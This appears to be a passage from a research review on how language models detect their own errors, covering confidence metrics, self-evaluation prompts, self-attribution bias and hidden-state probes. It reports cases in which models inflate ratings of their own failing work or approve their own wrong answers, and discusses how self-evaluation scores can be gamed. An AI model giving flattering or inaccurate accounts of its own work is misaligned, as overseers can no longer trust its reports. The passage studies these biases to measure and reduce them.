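Mixed difficulty is a more serious problem for tests of language models, because it can inflate the ratio as well as AUROC. Rahnev warns against combining difficulty levels because the theory assumes that all items are about equally hard. Servajean and Servajean's sentences presumably varied in difficulty, so a ratio of 0.90 doesn't show, and they don't claim, that Mistral had any special access to its own processing.

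### Free-text answers

A model that writes "Vienna" hasn't chosen between two fixed options, so it has no d′ in the usual sense. Researchers can force a fit by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item and confidence as the evidence. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which, Cacioli points out, keeps the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli had published ratios calculated this way, and withdrew them in favour of a measure from information theory:

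metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the confidence. If half the answers are right, H is 1 bit. If 80% of the right answers are rated "high" confidence and 80% of the wrong answers are rated "low", I is 0.28 bits and the score is 0.28.

Cacioli applied this to the token confidence of four small open models. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. The table covers the 5,000 questions from TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

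| Model | Right answers | Metacognitive information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The new score ranks the models in the same order as AUROC. It adjusts for the proportion of right answers but has no separate measure of skill to compare the confidence with, so it doesn't solve the original problem. It is still useful in practice, because across the four models it exactly tracked the gain in accuracy from keeping only the more confident half of the answers. That gain was 26 percentage points for the base version of Llama and 17 for Gemma.

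An earlier version of the study reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Much of this pattern came from errors in the marking program, which missed 53% of one model's right answers because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. With better marking, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and it dropped from first to third on metacognitive information. The pattern weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on the other set of questions. A further check by hand found that 18% of the answers the corrected program rejected were right.

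### The confidence scale

The confidence scale a model is given also affects the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six main models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and changed only the scale for stating confidence. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. The ratio was higher on a scale of 0 to 20 and much lower on a scale of 60 to 100, as the results for these three models show.

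| Model | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

These differences are as large as many differences between models, so comparing ratios from studies with different scales is risky. The size of the drop on the last scale may be partly due to the calculation. Dai and Wang counted a rating as high confidence if it was more than 90% of the way up the scale (or 95%, in a second version). A rating of 95 is above the 90% mark on a scale of 0 to 100, but it is only 87.5% of the way from 60 to 100. If a model kept writing 95 out of habit, its ratings would therefore be counted as low confidence instead of high. Dai and Wang also calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from confidence split by correctness, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply to their ratios too.

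### Too few errors

A good model makes few errors, so there are few on which to measure its self-monitoring. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 36 cases in which a model had to decide between Alzheimer-type and depression-related cognitive impairment, plus nine with no clear answer. Each of the 36 was given with three different prompts, for 108 scored answers per model. GPT-5 got 94.4% of them right, which left six errors, and its AUROC of 0.919 was the highest of the models tested.

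That accuracy means 102 right answers and six errors. Each error accounts for a sixth of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the score by 0.17. The six errors may not be independent, because the same case can produce an error under all three prompts. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. AUROC was also undefined in parts of *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where some models made no errors on the items used for the score.

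The ratio is even more fragile. GPT-4.1 nano made seven errors, from at most five of the 36 cases. In all seven, it attributed an Alzheimer-type case to depression. It never made the opposite mistake, so its false-alarm rate was zero and its uncorrected d′ was infinite. A standard correction changed the rate to 0.009, which gave a d′ of 3.46. With a meta-d′ of 1.07, the ratio was 0.31, but the AUROC was 0.876. An ideal judge with a d′ of 1.07 would have an AUROC of only about 0.67, so at least one of these scores is probably misleading. Nazzal treats the ratio as exploratory.

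Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person and excluded people who were more than 95% accurate. For language models, the number of errors is a better guide to whether there is enough data than the number of trials. The models Servajean and Servajean tested were right about 95% of the time, but each still made about a thousand errors over 20,000 sentences.

### Places inside an answer

All these studies score whole answers. Calculating the ratio for parts of an answer, such as the ten Einstein claims, would require several more assumptions.

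- **Each place involves a two-way choice.** An experimenter could offer the model Vienna and Prague for claim 5 and have it rate its confidence in the choice. But this would test a choice between supplied options, and the model might choose Prague there after writing Vienna on its own.
- **The places are separate trials.** In Maria's age problem, steps 3 to 7 depend on the misread age in step 2. Counting them as independent errors would make the evidence look stronger than it is.
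- **The places are about equally hard.** Einstein's birthplace and his 1911 professorship plainly aren't, so confidence that followed difficulty would raise the ratio.
- **One d′ applies to many answers.** A single answer with two errors is far too little data, so researchers would have to pool answers. As with a pooled AUROC, a good score might then not reflect any ability to locate errors.

Metacognitive information avoids the first assumption, because it needs no two-way choice, but the other problems remain.

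## Asking the model about its own work

Researchers can also show a model its finished answer and ask whether the answer is right. The model can then read the question and the whole answer together, which it couldn't do while writing. But besides its ability to recognise a mistake, its reply may reflect the wording of the request or a tendency to approve whatever it reads, or whatever it has written.

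### Forms of self-evaluation

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True). The prompt repeats the question, presents the model's answer as a "proposed answer", and offers two options, true and false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options add up to 1. For example, if the model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.75. Because the judgement is a single token, its probability isn't split among several good wordings, as the probability of an answer can be.

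In models of up to 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers overall. Without examples in the prompt, the scores were mostly close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, regardless of the judging model's size. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are close to the boundary between what it accepts and rejects, though a smaller model's errors may also just be more obvious.

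A model can also state its confidence as a number or phrase, or answer yes or no. Any of these forms can show where the model thinks its mistakes are if it judges each part of the answer separately. The replies below, about claim 5 of the Einstein answer, are invented.

| Form | Request | Reply | How it becomes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Is this claim true or false? | "True" has a probability of 0.45 | Flag claims below a threshold, such as 0.5 |
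| Stated confidence | How sure are you, from 0 to 100? | 70 | Flag claims below a threshold, or the few lowest |
| Yes-or-no check | Is this claim correct? | No | Flag every "no", or only the first one to find the first error |

Researchers attach confidence to claims, sentences or whole passages (*LoVeC*, 2025). A single rating for a passage can't show which part of it is wrong, so the prompt in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) gives the model a numbered list of statements and asks for a short explanation and a rating from 0 to 100 for each. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the model writes a confidence beside each claim as it answers. The researchers compare this with P(True), the probability the model assigns to the claim being true when asked afterwards.

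*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) applied P(True) to 3,528 claims from 987 responses. One small model, GPT-5.4-nano, wrote the responses, split them into claims, scored the claims and judged whether they were correct. The same factual error could therefore affect both a claim's score and the judgment of whether it was correct.

Having a model rate each part of its work doesn't always help. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to solve grade-school mathematics problems with a calculator and to answer series of questions about a text. The model rated its confidence either after each step or once for the whole response.

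| Task | AUROC, one rating for the whole | AUROC, a rating after each step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.556 | 0.546 |
| Questions about a text | 0.502 | 0.624 |

In mathematics, the model gave its highest rating to about 87% of the errors when it rated whole solutions, and to 90% when it rated steps. No threshold could catch those errors without flagging everything.

### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

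The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues had three stages. Gemma 3 27B first answered each question in a few words, without any reasoning, and chose one of ten confidence phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then received a new prompt with the question and its answer, and had to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, with its verdict added to the prompt, it answered the question again.

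Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. If each N counts as a flag, its approval of 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones means that 1,000 answers would divide up like this:

| | Flagged (N) | Approved (Y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 78 | 167 | 245 |
| Actually right | 15 | 740 | 755 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

Precision is about 84% and recall about 32%. A flagged answer is therefore well worth checking, but approval is very weak evidence that an answer is correct, since about 18% of approved answers are wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and Gemma flagged wrong and correct answers at the same rates as before, precision would fall to 46%.

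Gemma's sensitivity was fairly good, with a d′ of 1.67, but its criterion was 1.34 standard deviations towards approval. (Kumaran and colleagues write this as −1.34 because they count approvals of right answers as hits.) If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, a neutral criterion with the same sensitivity would raise Gemma's recall, the share of wrong answers it flags, from 32% to 80%. Gemma would also flag 20% of the right answers, and its precision would fall from 84% to 56%. So Gemma misses many errors because its criterion favours approval, but no criterion would give it both high recall and high precision.

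In the final stage, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had just approved. Its overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

### A second evaluation

Gemma rejected some of its own answers, even though the software had built each one from the tokens with the highest probability. Kumaran and colleagues explain this with a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. That signal may be weak, as with Vienna at 0.34, but it can't favour a different answer. A second-order system evaluates the finished answer using a signal partly independent of the one that produced it.

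The study compares these two processes to recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name but recognise that the name they came up with is wrong. Similarly, a model might write Vienna after "he became a full professor in", then connect the year with Prague when it rereads the whole claim.

If the second evaluation only repeated the first, an answer's probability should predict whether Gemma rejects it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by using three signals to predict which of the 1,764 wrong answers Gemma rejected.

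| Signal | AUROC for predicting rejection |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.481 |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 |
| Probe on the activity just after the answer | 0.958 |

Log-probability was no better than guessing. An appendix to the study gives 0.530 for log-probability and 0.703 for stated confidence, which leads to the same conclusion. The probe read the hidden state in layer 30 at the line break after the answer. Gemma's activity there can depend only on earlier text, and the request to verify comes later. Gemma's verdict was apparently mostly settled before the request.

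The score of 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdicts. It doesn't measure error detection, because every answer in this comparison is wrong. A probe could predict the verdicts perfectly even if they were useless, for example if Gemma rejected only answers that began with a vowel. Over all the questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

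The second evaluation wasn't clearly more accurate than the first, either. Stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for log-probability. The two signals are about equally good, but they differ somewhat in which answers get low scores.

Kumaran and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations of the verdicts. The words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted the verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.564. The researchers sampled 20 more answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer it. When they controlled for this estimate, the verdict probe still helped predict which answers Gemma would change.

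They then trained a second probe to predict the estimate, and found that its weights were almost perpendicular to those of the verdict probe. They concluded from this that the verdict is not a proxy for difficulty. But two probes with perpendicular weights can still give similar scores if the numbers in the hidden state vary together, so the angle is weaker evidence than it looks.

Interventions on 1,000 questions showed that the activity at the line break can affect the verdict. Overwriting the answer with averaged values reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, so Gemma's verdicts hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original layer 30 activity at the line break alone raised d′ to 0.89. Erasing only that activity had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer held the same information.

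The activity also weakly predicted whether Gemma could fix its error. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict combined.

A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a similar d′ of 1.63. Gemma, however, was far less inclined to approve its own answers on a different task, which was to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When "neither" was correct, Gemma approved only 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones.

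### Whether it matters whose text it is

Gemma approved its own wrong answers much more often than wrong answers written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions, and the prompt labeled each one "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer". Gemma approved 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same set of questions.

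This doesn't establish that Gemma favours its own work. Gemma's errors came only from questions it had got wrong, whereas GPT-4o's errors covered all the questions, including the many that Gemma could answer. This selection also meant that Gemma's errors were the wrong answers it found most plausible. A fairer test keeps the wrong text the same and changes only where it appears.

*Self-Correction Bench* does this by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In its simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the text continues with "The answer is 3." When this was part of the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there. When it was part of the user's message, the model pointed out the mistake. The benchmark measures the difference as follows:

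blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On school mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 65.5% when the error was in its own reply and 97.4% when it was in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 33%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. The table gives these models' average accuracy on the three parts of the benchmark.

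| Kind of error | In the model's reply | In the user's message | In the reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Injected errors in school mathematics | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Genuine model errors in harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

*Self-Correction Bench* reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. Shifting the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B towards the pattern for user text also raised the model's accuracy on the school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%.

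The two conditions differ in more than authorship, though. A user's message calls for a response, while a model may treat a reply that already contains an answer as finished. Nobody asked the models to check anything. Because the benchmark scores only final answers, it scores a silent correction the same as an explicit one.

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. GPT-5's ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 when its patches appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation. The AUROC was 0.92 when GPT-5 had written the patch in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. At 0.89, a failing patch is rated above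 a working one in about 11% of pairs, compared with 1% at 0.99.

The higher ratings went mainly to patches that failed. This was more than general leniency, because adding a point to every rating would have kept the patches in the same order and left GPT-5's AUROC unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. Across pairs of models, the inflation was greatest when the same model wrote and rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model outright that it had written some code made little difference, although they tested this on ratings of security risk.

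Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, looked for explicit corrections, which are closer to flags. They inserted a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model did not correct it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions they first repeated the wrong statement, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows how often the model named the statement and rejected it. Each row covers 30 tasks.

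| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

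At least one of the new labels produced a statistically significant rise in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Since repeating a statement also tells the model where to look, Chen and colleagues tried repeating it within the model's own reasoning. That raised Qwen's rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%.

They attribute the effect to the role label, the part of the conversation's format that marks who or what supplied the text. Their own controls suggest that the label's wording also matters, and that the word "memory" accounted for much of the effect. The correction rate was 30.0% when a system message used a nonsense label in place of "memory", and 33.3% when the statement was put in plain brackets. The main comparison also lacks a control with correct statements, so some of the rise may come from models objecting to anything that appears in their memory, whether or not it is wrong.

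### Missing knowledge or a habit of not objecting

When a model corrects an error in a user's message but leaves the same error in its own reply, the cause is something other than missing knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* traces this blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction, because people who write example replies seldom leave mistakes in them. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

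Models that reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot. Chen and colleagues likewise found that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rejected the wrong statement in all 57 trials, wherever it appeared. Most leading models now reason this way, so the blind spot is probably much smaller in them. It may not have disappeared entirely, since GPT-5 also reasons before answering and still overrated its failing patches.

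Chen and colleagues suggest more specifically that a model can check an earlier thought but hasn't learned to treat it as a separate object that it can name and reject. A statement from somebody else is already such an object. This would explain why models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong statement, but not the result for GPT-5, which had a definite patch to rate and was still a worse judge of its own work.

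Missing knowledge matters much more for natural errors. *Self-Correction Bench* took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of errors. In those cases, at least, the model had the knowledge but hadn't used it. In the rest, the model may have been unable to see the error, or may have seen it but been unable to find the right answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

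The average blind spot of 64.5% comes from errors that models could usually correct when a user presented them, so it doesn't measure the share of natural errors that a model knows about but doesn't mention. Gemma's trivia answers seem to involve both problems. Its criterion leaned heavily towards approval, its sensitivity was limited, and when it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was usually wrong too.

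### How self-evaluation can be gamed

Approving every answer gives high accuracy when most answers are right, just as flagging nothing did for the Einstein answer. Gemma's verdicts were correct about 82% of the time, against 75.5% for a model that always replied Y. If 95% of the answers were right and Gemma approved right and wrong answers at the same rates, always replying Y would be slightly more accurate than Gemma.

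Models also approve too readily when they judge others' work. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this agreeableness bias. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that such judges reject fewer than 25% of wrong outputs. A majority vote doesn't fix this, because the judges all share the bias. *Beyond Consensus* instead estimates the bias from answers with known labels and corrects for it. Researchers who have P(True), not only a verdict, can also use labelled answers to choose a better threshold.

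A stock hedge has the opposite effect. Adding "I may be mistaken about this" to all ten Einstein claims is the same as flagging them all, although it may sound honest and careful.

Prompts can encourage such hedging. The prompt in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) tells the model to avoid overconfidence and to give middling scores to claims that are uncertain or incomplete. A model might respond by lowering all its scores. If their order stayed the same, the AUROC would too, but many more claims could fall below a fixed threshold and be flagged. So if a new prompt changes the number of flags, the model hasn't necessarily become better or worse at finding errors.

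Small differences in wording can also affect explicit corrections. Chen and colleagues tried five versions of their request to Qwen2.5 72B. When the wrong statement appeared only in the model's own reasoning, the share of explicit corrections ranged from 10% to 33%. A request to point out any wrong value "by name" produced the highest rate. Warning the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors produced a rate of just 3.3%. Each version was tested on only 30 tasks, so some of this variation is chance.

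An instruction can also suppress checking. When a wrong statement was presented as memory, Qwen normally adopted it in 3.3% of cases, but this rose to 70% when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it. P(True) can also depend on the prompt. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that models' multiple-choice answers can change with the order and labels of the options. That study also varies the languages of the question, the answer and the verification request separately, whereas earlier work changed them all at once. Reporting the range of results from several versions of a prompt makes it harder to select only a flattering result.

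A model can also judge its work without inspecting it, by solving the problem again and comparing the results. This is a good way to detect a wrong final answer, but it doesn't reveal which step went wrong. In Maria's age problem, a model that got six years on a second attempt would detect that −9 was wrong but might not find the misread age.

Kadavath and colleagues' most successful prompt on short questions worked partly in this way. It showed the model five of its own answers to a question and asked whether a particular one was true. In their example about the third president of the United States, Thomas Jefferson appeared twice among the five and the other names once each. Anyone who counted the names would have a reason to doubt James Monroe, without knowing any history. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* keeps the two sources of evidence apart.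 It measures stated confidence and agreement with three further answers separately, and only then averages them:

combined score = (stated confidence + share of further answers that agree) / 2

If a model states 0.9 confidence in a claim and only one of its three further answers supports it, the combined score is 0.62. Reporting the stated confidence and the support from further answers separately shows how much each contributes to the score.

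Chen and colleagues found that how often a model rejects a wrong statement can differ widely from how often it solves the problem. When the wrong statement was only in its own reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected it but reached the right final answer in 70% of cases. When the statement also appeared as a tool's result, the model rejected it in 3.3% of cases and got 86.7% of the final answers right. When it appeared as memory, the model rejected it in 86.7% of cases but got only 56.7% right, although the fall from 70% could be chance. Judging error detection by the final answers would therefore rank these conditions in the wrong order.

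Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step directly test whether a model checks its reasoning, because a model that only solved the problem again would approve them. Mavi and colleagues found 60 such cases among 879 mathematics solutions. In one, the model invented ages for two people, but the answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of their ages. The model's stated confidence identified 5% of the 60 when it rated whole solutions and none when it rated each step. Solving the problems again may not explain this result, since the model also gave most of its other errors the highest rating. GPT-4.1 mini caught half of the 60 when it read the whole solutions, so at least some of the faults were detectable.

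## Reading error signals from internal activity

Researchers can use a probe to look for signs of an error without asking the model anything. The probe that Kumaran and colleagues trained on Gemma's activity gave one score for each finished answer. To find the wrong parts of a long answer, a probe has to score every token. Obeso and colleagues built such probes for five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

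### Building a token-level probe

Their method has five steps, shown here with claim 5 of the Einstein answer.

1. Collect answers and label the entities in them as right or wrong. Here "1911" is right and "Vienna" is wrong. Each token takes the label of its entity, and tokens outside any entity count as right. (The labels came from Claude with web search, and the audit described earlier found many mistakes in them.)
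2. Run the model over each answer and save every token's hidden state at one layer. Obeso and colleagues used the layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.
3. Fit a logistic regression that turns a hidden state into an error score between 0 and 1.
4. Give each entity the score of its highest-scoring token.
5. Test the probe on answers to questions that the training data didn't include.

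The formula in step 3 is

error score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Step 4 accounts for errors that may sit in only a small part of an entity, as with "born in 2002". Early in training, the probe is trained to match the label of every token, with tokens inside entities counting ten times as much as the rest. Later, training puts more weight on the highest score in each entity. This fits the finding in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that the error signal is strongest at the tokens that carry the exact answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on this finding and reads activity mainly at those tokens, such as "Columbia" in an answer about the capital of South Carolina.

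Scoring an entity by its highest token score favours long entities. If token scores were random, a 13-token entity would outscore a 5-token one 72% of the time. In Obeso and colleagues' data, the median length is 5 tokens, and longer marked spans often cover a false relation between real entities, so length alone could predict some errors. They compare the probes with confidence scores that use the same rule, so the rule doesn't obviously favour the probes.

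The test also gives the probe the start and end of each entity. A program that flags errors in new text has to find these boundaries itself, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a separate probe to do this.

### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues also tested a stronger detector, which had LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights) in the layers below the probe. Training could therefore change the activity as well as the probe. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. To compute semantic entropy, they had the model continue the text ten times from just before each entity, grouped the continuations by meaning, and measured how widely they were spread across the groups.

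| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the long factual answers, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct entities, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the wrong ones, the linear probe caught 65%, and entropy caught 30%. If a tenth of the entities were wrong, only 44% of the entities that the probe with adapters flagged would be errors.

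The long answers are the best evidence here for localization, but the AUROC seems to pool entities from all the answers, so part of it may come from telling weak answers from strong ones. The trivia test is easier than it looks because it includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. In mathematics, each solution got the score of its highest-scoring token, which tests only detection and gives long solutions more chances of a high score.

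Probes don't always beat token confidence on short answers. On trivia with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave seven older models 500 trivia questions each. Token confidence beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5 7B, token confidence scored 0.75 and the probe 0.67. They trained their probes on far fewer examples than Obeso and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference.

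Asking the model worked much less well on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained a false statement, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly. Either the activity held information that the models couldn't report when asked, or the probe's training had added something.

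As a practical test, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's error score passed 0.5 and replaced its answer with "I don't know". Per 1,000 hard factual questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from about 212 to 96. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for real use.

### Reading other models' answers

If a probe relies on information available only to the model that wrote a text, it should do worse on text by another model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of the five models and tested it on answers from the other four. Each probe scored its own model's activity as that model read the answer, without access to the activity of the model that wrote it.

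The probes' AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on their own model's text. Given the same preceding text, a model's hidden states are the same when it rereads its own text as when it wrote it, so the comparison includes any information those states held during writing. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that aren't specific to one model.

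The small loss is strong evidence that a good score doesn't require access to the author's processing, but it doesn't show how much that access helps, because a knowledgeable reader could make up for lacking it. Consistent with this, larger models made better detectors, although they also had more adapter weights. Every detector also did better on text by smaller models, perhaps because larger models state correct facts that the detector's model doesn't know.

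The result also doesn't mean that a probe trained on one model will work on another. The hidden states of different models don't line up, and *CHORD* (2026) reports that detectors based on them often transfer poorly. Simhi and colleagues found that a probe was worse at detecting a model's errors when the probe's training data hadn't been built around what that model knows and gets wrong.

Probes seem to lose more performance when the task changes than when the text comes from a different author. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), moving a probe between two sets of financial questions lowered its AUROC by about 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the model's output probabilities. Obeso and colleagues found that, on long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

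### Predicting arithmetic errors

Arithmetic errors are easy to identify because a program can compute the right answer exactly. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and used probes to read its internal activity at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. The errors occurred naturally and came from the same model that the probes read.

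The experiment used 800 sums, half of which Gemma got wrong, and held back 30% for testing. The detectors had to predict whether the first digit of Gemma's answer was right, since most of its errors affected that digit. One type of detector used two probes, one to predict the digit Gemma would write and one to predict the correct digit, and reported an error when they disagreed. Some of these probes treated the ten digits as points on a circle, because Gemma's hidden states were arranged roughly that way. Another type was a small neural network that predicted the error directly. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate in the later layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

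The next test was closer to localization. Gemma solved word problems that needed only addition, writing each step as an equation. The detectors classified each of 685 steps at its equals sign. Detectors trained on such steps reached 80% to 90%. Those trained only on the plain sums reached about 85%, so they can't have depended on the wording of the problems.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector trained on plain sums to decide which steps Gemma should redo. Of the 200 steps it flagged, 178 were wrong, a precision of 89%. High precision was easier to reach because about half the steps in this collection were wrong. With the prompt wording that worked best, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left the other 22, which were already correct, unchanged.

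### Errors planted in the context

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied injected errors. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps from 12 templates. From these they made 1,400 worked solutions (traces), 500 without errors and 900 with a wrong result at one step. In a problem that begins with three boxes of 12 pencils, for example, the solution might give the total as 37. The later steps followed from the wrong value. The five kinds of error were: a result one too high, a wrong operation, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage taken from the wrong side (70% for 30%).

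Goel and colleagues applied a linear probe to either the hidden state of the last token or the average hidden state over all tokens. They tested whether the probe's score revealed the planted error, and whether the same score predicted that the error would spoil the final answer, meaning that the model got the answer wrong with the error but right without it. The last column of the table shows how well the best signal from the output probabilities revealed the planted error.

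| Model | Probe: planted error | Probe: spoiled answer | Output probabilities: planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning at length | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The models' written output gave almost no sign of the error, and the four models without extended reasoning never expressed doubt. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the models kept to ratings at the two ends of the scale, and their answers were about equally likely to be wrong at either end. Goel and colleagues had predicted that a probe score that stayed high over several steps would be a better sign of a wrong answer than a single high peak, but neither pattern predicted wrong answers.

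They describe this as knowing but not saying. But the detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a probe on the average of all tokens scored about 0.91 at layer 0, which contains only the model's stored representation of each token, before any processing of the text. So the probe could identify most of the altered traces from the tokens they contained, such as an unusual number or the wrong unit. At the last token, AUROC jumped from 0.5 at layer 0 to about 0.9 at layer 1, perhaps only because layer 1 is where that token's hidden state first includes information from the rest of the text.

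The failure to predict spoiled answers is also hard to interpret. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without a planted error, and the errors usually lowered this by a few points, so there were few spoiled answers to predict. The probe had also learned only to separate traces with errors from traces without them, so among traces that all contain an error, its score would not necessarily predict what the model does next. A probe trained on spoiled answers might do better.

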